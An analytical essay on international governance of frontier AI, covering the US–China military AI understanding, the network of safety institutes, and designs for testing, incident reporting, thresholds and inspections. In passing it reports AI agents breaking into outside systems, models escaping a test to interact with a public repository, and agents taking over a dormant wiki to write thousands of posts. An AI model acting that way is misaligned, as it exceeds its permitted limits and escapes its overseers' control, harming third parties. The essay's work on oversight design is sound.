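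After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the American side mostly publicised an agreement on military AI. Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". In November 2024, Biden and Xi had made the narrower statement that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government has explained how the new understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The two governments would still have to decide which actions are "major" and whether an officer who approves a machine's target list in ten seconds counts as involved.

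The Shenzhen understanding also places no limit on frontier models. Either country could keep humans involved in military AI decisions and still train models of any kind, however dangerous. Bessent said the understanding would not affect the competition for AI supremacy, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

That competition got worse in the same week, when the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in overseas data centres on 16 November and China threatened countermeasures (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. A dispute over chips could easily end the talks on AI, since neither side has promised to continue them.

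For now these talks take place outside the network, and nine of its ten members have no part in them. The incident channel connects only the United States and China. If an American AI agent broke into hospital computers in Nairobi, the US government could have a direct line to China about it but none to Kenya. The two powers might also agree on terms that suit them, such as a very high threshold for what counts as a serious incident, and leave other countries to adopt them.

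The network could still supply much of what the United States and China need. Brookings notes that the two countries' technical counterparts didn't match up in earlier talks. Testers would probably match up better than diplomats because they can work on the same concrete task. American officials could bring the network's published guidance to the next meeting without revealing secrets, and Chinese experts could say which parts they would use.

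A joint test would be the natural next step. A Chinese laboratory could repeat the American and British tests of the open Chinese model Kimi K3, and the two sides could then compare scores and find out why they differed. They would have to leave out tests that could help an attacker, and they would learn nothing about each other's secret models. But a joint test would cost little and give both governments some idea of whether they could rely on each other's results in a more serious agreement.

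The American centre has a stated aim of countering authoritarian influence, so it may not want to run such an exercise in the network's name. It could instead run one with China alone and publish the results. This seems the most realistic way for China to take part in the network's work over the next year or two, because the other members wouldn't have to agree to admit China, and China wouldn't have to join a group that the United States helped to found.

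### What other states have asked for

The leaders who signed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models in September want something broader than talks between two powers. They asked companies to accept testing, UN members to explore a new institution, and governments to share reports of serious incidents and coordinate common standards. They also want countries in every region to have "scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation", according to the text published by the President of Finland.

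The first 22 signatures came from the leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. The group did not include the United States or China, but it did include Germany, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, where American companies are building very large data centres. *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) notes that the signatories set no thresholds and created no new agency, so they could agree without settling the difficult questions. The first list included only two African countries and no Latin American ones.

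Leaders were no closer to a common plan at the UN General Assembly that month, although almost two-thirds mentioned AI in their speeches. Türkiye proposed a UN convention and Singapore a framework convention, a treaty that sets out general duties and leaves the details to later agreements. Germany and Singapore wanted mandatory testing and incident reporting. Britain asked for global principles, and Austria for an instrument on autonomous weapons. Some of these proposals are compatible, since a framework convention could require testing in general terms and leave the methods to the institutes. A set of principles, however, would give the institutes no legal role.

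The UN already has two bodies for AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses existing research and reports once a year. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together to discuss policy, and held its first meeting in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 (Tehran Times' *Iran becomes a founding member of WAICO*). Neither can produce binding law, as Magliveras argues, but the UN's climate panel can't either, and governments adopted the climate convention two years after that panel's first report. The AI panel doesn't test models, so it will depend on others for evidence. The network could provide some evidence that doesn't come from a single government or company.

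At an AI safety summit hosted by Barbados in Bridgetown on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a principles-based framework on AI risks within a year. He suggested that governments could start with shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for independent oversight, according to AFP's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

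A year might be enough to agree on principles, but it would be very short for a treaty. Guterres also leaves office at the end of December, so his successor, whom UN members have yet to choose, will have to decide whether to keep the deadline. AFP judged that international regulation looks like "little more than a pipe dream" while the two leading powers compete. That is fair if regulation means a treaty that both sign, but other countries could still act without them.

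### A club or a universal body

Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr think the other countries should begin by forming a club. Its members would set conditions on market access, pool money for safety research, share testing facilities and create a common system for reporting incidents, according to PYMNTS. The aim is partly to push the United States and China to strengthen their own safeguards.

A club of willing states can leave out governments that would weaken the rules, and it can start as soon as a few large markets agree. Companies would find its rules harder to ignore than a UN declaration, because they would lose customers if they didn't comply. The members could adopt the network's test methods directly, and four or five of them might already have institutes able to use those methods.

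But the countries LaForge and Orr name (India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU members) have not yet shown that they want the same thing. Only South Africa and some EU countries were among the first to sign the Call for Control. Brazil and South Africa belong to WAICO, while Japan and South Korea depend on the United States for their defence. Washington could offer each country a separate deal to stay out, and the club would lose much of its power if two or three accepted.

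A universal body would be harder to break up than a club of countries, but it would also be much harder to create. Any large group of countries could slow it down, and the United States could do so alone if the body worked by consensus. Its main practical advantage is that it would cover more countries. A developer that disliked a club's rules could move its data centre to a country outside the club, and anyone in that country could go on using an open model the club had banned. Broad membership would also make it easier to call the club's tests an international standard.

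Countries in Africa, Latin America and much of Asia also object that in a club, others would write the rules for them. At Bridgetown, the Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. The participants asked for stronger institutions in the Global South and proposed regional pools of AI chips for several countries to share (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). China has made the same complaint a large part of its case for WAICO. If the network offers these countries only rules that are already written, WAICO will look more attractive to them, even with weaker safety expertise.

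Including other states would also help with testing. A model that refuses dangerous requests in English may answer them in Swahili or Bengali, and testers who speak those languages can tell a harmless answer from a harmful one. Local testers also know which systems their country depends on. A small country may have one electricity company and one main hospital, so an attack that would be a nuisance in Germany could be a national emergency there.

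Testing capacity needn't be very expensive if countries share it. If the 15 members of the Caribbean Community each contributed $500,000 a year, they would have $7.5 million, three-quarters of what Congress gave the American centre. They couldn't expect early access to proprietary American models, but they could test open models, which are cheap and therefore the ones poorer countries are most likely to run themselves. After a few years of this work, their testers would also know enough to question international rules instead of just accepting them.

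A club could answer part of the objection by publishing its membership conditions and paying for testers from poorer members to take part from the beginning. Forming one would be faster than waiting for all 193 UN members, and it would be less likely to drive countries towards a rival system than a group that admitted new members only by invitation. At first, it would still exclude the United States and China, and the models their companies trained at home.

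The first serious chance to form such a club is the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027, where LaForge and Orr want these countries to agree on red lines for developers. The UN's Global Dialogue meets in New York the same year, and Britain hosts the G20 in November. The G20 includes the United States, China and every country on LaForge and Orr's list except the smaller EU members, which the EU represents. If the willing countries came to the G20 with a common test already in their laws, the United States and China would have to decide whether to help write the next version or let others do it.

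## How a binding institution could be designed

A company may tell a tester things it would hide from an official who could fine it, so the safety institutes might lose much of the information they now get if they gained regulatory power. The argument's sixth premise is that governments can design a binding body without this loss. They probably can, if the institutes keep testing and a separate body imposes the penalties. But no design will cover a model that a company uses only internally unless the company's home government agrees to it.

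### Testers who don't punish

Britain deliberately set up its institute without regulatory powers. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) said the institute would not certify any system as safe or take responsibility for release decisions. It suggested the institute might become a trusted intermediary between companies, because competition law and trade secrecy discourage them from sharing information directly.

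Companies responded well. AISI says its close collaborations with them gave it "privileged access to their development approaches". Hiring staff from Google DeepMind and other leading laboratories also helped it build trust, according to CEPA, an American think tank.

There is older evidence from aviation that people confide more in someone who can't punish them. In 1975 the FAA, the American aviation regulator, asked pilots to report their own mistakes and near misses. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences, so the next year NASA, which has no power over them, began collecting the reports. NASA removes the names, and a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days normally escapes a penalty. These protections don't cover accidents or crimes. NASA has received more than two million reports.

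But relying on goodwill has drawbacks. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?*, evaluators said that current practices suit companies better than regulators or the public. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers have also limited what outside evaluators could see and given them very little time. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) advised the institutes to stick to technical work and leave regulation to others, but warned that the voluntary relationship might make governments less willing to regulate effectively. Goodwill also doesn't guarantee access, and in September 2026 Anthropic left AISI out of testing Mythos 5.1.

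### A member of the network that can punish

The EU AI Office belongs to the network and has had enforcement powers since August 2026. The Commission can fine a company just for refusing to provide documents or access, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). The office can also begin with a structured dialogue. If the company offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter, which gives the company a reason to cooperate early.

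So far, the prospect of punishment hasn't ended cooperation. OpenAI gave the Commission access to a new model before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect, IAPP reported. In July, both OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their agents' break-ins before telling the public, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. Enforcement was only days away, which may have encouraged them.

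Anthropic was slower to share Mythos. It offered access to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, in late May, but the two sides argued for months over the terms, and American restrictions on foreign users complicated the talks. ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). The Commission's new powers may have helped, since it had said it would secure access from August if necessary, but Washington had also eased its restrictions by then. Neither ENISA, which is backed by a regulator, nor the British institute, which can't punish anyone, got access to Mythos 5.1.

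There is less evidence of candour. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the Commission has admitted that OpenAI did not file a required incident report after its models escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a public software repository. OpenAI did report that its agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki and written about 18,000 posts there, but the Commission wouldn't say when it received the report (The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*).

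The European experience shows that a regulator can still get access, but four months is too short to tell whether companies have become more guarded. Few developers would give up the EU's market, which gives it an advantage that most of the network's members lack. If Kenya gave its institute the power to fine OpenAI, the company could stop talking to it and lose little.

### Separating the science from the rules

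ControlAI, a campaign group, wants to turn AISI into an independent regulator. That would let people who understand the tests enforce standards. But the same officials would have to defend their own measurements when a company challenged a penalty, and companies would probably share less information with them.

Governments separated scientific assessment from rule-making in climate policy. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reviews published research, and the parties to the climate convention negotiate what to do about it. Because the panel sets no targets, a government can accept its findings without agreeing to cut emissions. But a full cycle of reports takes five to seven years, and governments approve each summary line by line. That procedure would work badly for frontier AI, because a finding about a model concerns one company's product, and that company's home government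 would have a strong reason to argue over every word. Separating the science from the rules also doesn't keep a government involved in either. In January 2026, President Trump ordered the United States to leave both the panel and the convention.

Accident investigation is a better model. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but can't fine an airline or ground an aircraft. Congress made it independent of the Transportation Department in 1975, partly so it could criticise the department's own regulators. The department must answer the board's recommendations within 90 days, but it can reject them. Regroup Playbook argues that separating investigation from legal liability has made pilots, airlines and manufacturers more willing to report problems. Regulators still punish gross negligence and wilful misconduct.

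The safety institutes could work similarly. The law would require companies to report a few kinds of events to a regulator, such as a model crossing a capability threshold or breaking into an outside system. Companies could tell an institute about everything else in confidence, and the regulator would agree not to punish honest mistakes reported this way.

A confidential channel would help with cases like the German wiki because reports wouldn't have to fit into categories. OpenAI complained that nobody had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the company has signed the EU's code of practice, which does set reporting deadlines, but that a wiki full of agents' posts doesn't fit neatly into any of the code's categories.

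Anonymity would be difficult, though. NASA can protect a pilot by removing the name from a report, because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots. A report about a frontier model that escaped from its test could come from only a handful of companies. The companies would need legal protection instead, such as a rule that nobody can use the report against them in court. American law already keeps the safety board's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages.

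### Four designs

An informal network would leave the institutes roughly as they are, and countries would adopt their methods in national law. The Atlantic Council compares this with the internet, where independent organisations follow shared technical standards without a central authority. Governments could also approve private testers. Kalkar and colleagues report that a law California passed in September 2026 lets testing organisations apply for official recognition but doesn't require developers to hire one.

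A framework treaty would commit governments to general duties and leave the details to later protocols. The network would become the treaty's technical body, with a permanent staff and a legal mandate to define the tests.

A ratings organisation would judge whether each country's laws and regulators met a common standard, as Trager has proposed. The network would supply the organisation with test methods and some of its assessors.

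An inspection agency would have a legal right to enter companies and test their models, and the institutes would supply many of its inspectors. Belfield sees certifying countries and monitoring companies as two ends of a spectrum, so governments could start with ratings and add inspections later.

The table gives a workable version of each design, but governments could combine their features.

| | Informal network | Framework treaty | Ratings organisation | Inspection agency |
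|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Legal basis** | National laws | Treaty and protocols | Declaration, then national laws | Treaty with a right of entry |
| **Membership** | Any country that passes a law | Open to all states | A core group writes the rules, and all countries are rated | Must include host states |
| **Voting** | None | Consensus on duties, two-thirds on technical lists | Consensus, without the rated country | Majority, without the inspected country |
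| **Funding** | Each government pays for its own institute | Members' contributions | Members' contributions | Contributions and a levy on developers |
| **Confidentiality** | Each country's own law | Members share results but not raw data | Few secrets needed, since laws are public | Tests run on company premises |
| **Sanctions** | National fines and market bans | National penalties, with trade measures if a protocol allows them | Public list and trade restrictions | Required safeguards, then loss of chips or trade |
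| **Speed of amendment** | Depends on each parliament | Months for lists, years for duties | Months | Months for tests, years for powers |
| **What the institutes do** | Write methods and advise their governments | Define and run the treaty's tests | Help to assess national regulators | Supply inspectors and testers |

An informal network is the easiest to start because no government has to wait for another, but a government can also leave without breaking a promise. A ratings organisation would give companies the least reason to worry about trade secrets, but it would also know the least about any particular model. An inspection agency would know the most but cost much more.

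An agency that employed 300 people at an average annual cost of $400,000 each and spent $80 million a year on computing would need $200 million a year. Under the United Nations' scale of contributions, the United States would pay 22 percent and China about 20 percent, so either could damage the agency by withholding its share. A 0.1 percent levy on developers' revenue would raise the whole sum if their combined revenue were $200 billion.

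The levy should go into a common fund rather than directly to the testers. Kalkar and colleagues note that when a company hires its own evaluator, the payment can create a conflict of interest. With a fund, companies would no longer pay their evaluators directly, but the host states would still have to pass laws to collect the levy from most of the companies that owe it.

Even with enough money, a new agency would have trouble finding staff, because it would be competing with the EU's office, the national institutes and the companies for the same specialists. The EU's office had 40 people working on AI safety before its powers took effect, according to Agence Europe. The think tank Pour Demain, cited by Christoph, recommends at least 160 by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. Governments might do better to second staff from the institutes for two or three years at a time, so that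 the institutes get them back with experience of inspections.

### What a threshold should trigger

The institutes are best placed to explain what a test score means, but ministers should choose the threshold, because the choice depends on how much risk the public should bear. Kalkar and colleagues also think that evaluators shouldn't decide which risks justify regulation, partly to avoid accusations of ideological capture. An institute might report that models scoring above 30 percent can usually break into a small firm's network, and those scoring above 60 percent into a hospital's. Ministers could then choose a threshold and give a court their reason for it. The EU already divides the work this way. A panel of independent scientists can send the AI Office a formal alert about a systemic risk, and the office decides whether to evaluate the model.

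Governments then have to decide how to respond when a model crosses the threshold. Talks would be the easiest response to agree on, and the leaders who signed the Call for Control asked governments to consider them. But the model would keep running while governments arranged the talks.

Some campaigners want much stricter controls. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, called for licences before development and release, and for a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, especially AI that improves itself (Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*). A halt offers the most protection when a model really is dangerous. But if a high score on a test for dangerous capabilities triggered a halt automatically, developers would have a reason to test less rigorously.

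Extra safeguards are a better automatic response. The company could move the model to isolated computers, restrict which staff can use it and monitor it as it runs. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that regulators might restrict a model's internet access until its developer had dealt with the safety problem.

Because some alarms will be false, it matters that halting a model costs more than isolating and monitoring it. Suppose a company earns or saves $10 million a day by using a model internally. A 30-day halt would cost it $300 million, while isolating and monitoring the model would cost $20 million. If one alarm in four is false, automatic halts would waste $300 million for every four alarms, compared with $20 million for safeguards. It therefore makes sense to require safeguards within days, hold talks within weeks, and order a halt if the company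 can't show that the safeguards work. If a model has already escaped, a regulator should be able to order a halt immediately.

### Keeping the rules up to date

The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals shows how a treaty can change quickly. Its parties can tighten the limits on a chemical that is already listed. They try to reach consensus, but if they fail, a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developing and developed countries is enough. Six months after the parties receive notice, the new limit binds all of them, including those that voted against it. But adding a new chemical requires a formal amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

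An AI treaty could have three parts that change at different speeds. The treaty itself would contain the lasting duty, for example that nobody may run a model with a listed dangerous capability without approved safeguards. The parties would set thresholds by a vote like the one in the Montreal Protocol on ozone. The institutes would replace the test tasks, within weeks if necessary. They could distribute new tasks quickly because several of them already use Inspect, AISI's open-source testing software, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out.

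Keeping each threshold in force until the parties agree on a new one would be safer than making it expire after a year. Annual expiry would stop governments from forgetting to update a threshold, but a country that disliked the threshold could get rid of it by blocking the replacement. A test result should expire when the developer updates the model, because, as Kalkar and colleagues argue, evaluators then need to reassess it.

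### Limiting the host state's veto

A country that hosts frontier developers will be tempted to block findings against them. A useful model is the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which the executive council can stop a surprise inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours, with neither the accuser nor the accused taking part.

If an AI agency had a 15-member board and a finding about an American model needed the support of two-thirds of the other 14 members, it would take ten votes to pass. Five countries could then block it on behalf of the United States. Under a rule like the one for chemical weapons, the finding would stand unless three-quarters of the others rejected it, so the United States would have to persuade 11 of them. The agency could also require two institutes to confirm the result, at least one of them outside the host country, and let the host publish its objections.

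A powerful country can still get around voting rules. At the World Trade Organization, a panel's ruling stands unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. The United States couldn't change that rule by itself, but it blocked the appointment of new appeal judges until the appeals court stopped working in December 2019. An AI agency would need a way to keep its posts filled if one country refused to cooperate, perhaps by letting officials stay in office until the board chose their successors.

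Economic pressure would be harder to prevent, because a rule that keeps the United States out of a vote would not stop it from threatening the countries that do vote. After the EU announced an €890 million fine against Google under a law other than the AI Act, Trump warned that the bloc would pay "a very big price", according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). An EU official admitted to AFP that Europe may hesitate to use its full powers against American AI companies because it depends on their technology (The New Indian Express).

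### Models that anyone can download

Open models need different rules because nobody can recall every copy and users can remove the safeguards. A regulator should therefore judge an open model before its release, based on its full abilities without safeguards. If the model failed the test, its developer could still offer it through an interface, where the developer can monitor users and cut them off.

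This would put developers of open models at a disadvantage, and some would say it protects the large companies that keep their weights secret. The complaint is reasonable, particularly because open models allow universities and poorer countries to do research they couldn't otherwise afford. Governments could reduce the harm by restricting only models that cross a threshold for serious danger and by paying for small developers' tests.

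The rule would be very difficult to enforce against a developer in a country outside the treaty, but the institutes could at least give advance warning. Open models are only months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, so after the release of a closed model that crosses a cyber threshold, governments would have roughly half a year to find and fix weaknesses in hospitals, banks and power companies before open models catch up.

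### A dangerous model that never leaves the building

Suppose a company in California finishes training a model that it plans to use only internally, for programming. On 10 March, the company's testers find that the model succeeds in 170 of 200 attempts to break into practice networks. This 85 percent success rate is too far above the agreed threshold of 50 percent to be explained by measurement error. The model has not escaped, and no one has been harmed.

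The table assumes that the informal network works with existing laws. For the other three designs, it assumes that the United States has joined and that developers must tell their national regulator within ten days of a crossing. Under the framework treaty, the regulator then has five days to tell the technical body.

| Design | First outsiders to learn | When | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal network | California's emergency office | By about June | The federal government, mostly through informal pressure |
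| Framework treaty | American regulator, then the technical body | 20 March, then 25 March | American regulator, while other parties can call talks |
| Ratings organisation | American regulator | 20 March | American regulator, while other countries can only lower the American rating |
| Inspection agency | Resident inspector | 11 March | The agency can require safeguards, but a halt needs a board vote and an American order |

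The informal network is slow because few laws cover models that have caused no harm. California requires large developers to send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The state has no general power to switch off a model. A bipartisan bill proposed in July would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down or slow down dangerous models, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Cyber Incident Spurs US 'AI Kill Switch' Legislation* (2026).

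The EU might never hear about the model. Its deadlines for reporting serious incidents range from two days for the most severe (Fortune, 2026) to 15 days, but no serious incident has occurred here. An employee could alert the AI Office anonymously through the channel described in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). The office would then probably ask for documents, since the Commission told Soares that a provider's duties run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". But its strongest measure, taking a model off the European market, would have no effect because this model was never on that market.

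Under a framework treaty, the technical body could send two institutes to repeat the test on the company's own computers. If they confirmed the score by late April, the American regulator would have to explain why it had or hadn't required safeguards. The British and Japanese governments couldn't stop the model, but they would know what it could do and could tell their banks and hospitals to strengthen their defences. They would have this information only if the treaty required the technical body to share confirmed findings with all parties.

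A ratings organisation would help mainly before March, by pushing the United States to pass the law that required the company to report. It could do little about this model, since the organisation's next review might be years away. If the American regulator received the report and ignored it, other countries might not find out until that review.

The inspection agency would respond fastest, because its inspector could watch the original test and read the transcripts the next day. The agency could then check that the company had cut the model's internet access and was still monitoring the model. But if the company refused an order to stop using the model, American courts or police would have to enforce it.

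If the United States stayed out, the agency would have no inspectors at American AI companies, and the treaty's technical body would receive no reports from them. A low rating might reduce American companies' trade somewhat, but it would reveal nothing about their models. Foreign governments would then depend on leaks, intelligence and what the companies chose to disclose.

### A possible sequence

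Governments could start with steps that don't require a treaty or the agreement of the United States and China, and wait to grant the most intrusive powers until the institutes have shown that their methods work.

| Step | New law needed? | Host states needed? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The institutes test the same open model and publish how closely their scores agree | No | No |
| 2. The network creates a small permanent staff and a shared fund | No | No |
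| 3. Institutes open confidential channels for near misses | Yes, to protect companies that report | No, but American protection would matter most |
| 4. Several countries adopt the same test and reporting duty | Yes | No for models on sale, yes for internal ones |
| 5. A host state lets a joint team test one internal model | Probably not, if the company agrees | Yes |
| 6. Governments adopt a framework treaty, with the network as its technical body | Yes | No to start, yes to cover their internal models |
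| 7. A protocol adds inspections and the power to require safeguards or a halt | Yes | Yes |

Progress on the first four steps would make the others easier to negotiate, because the host states could examine a working system. But governments shouldn't wait for all four before trying the fifth. A joint test of one internal model would show whether foreign testers can protect a company's secrets and still learn enough to be useful.

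The leading companies have made it easier for governments to ask for such a test. According to Aguirre, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face asked the UN Security Council in September 2026 for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. Britain could propose a trial in which American and British testers examine a model together on the developer's premises. The American government would decide in advance which results could leave the country. If Washington refused even this trial, Britain would know not to spend years negotiating for inspectors.
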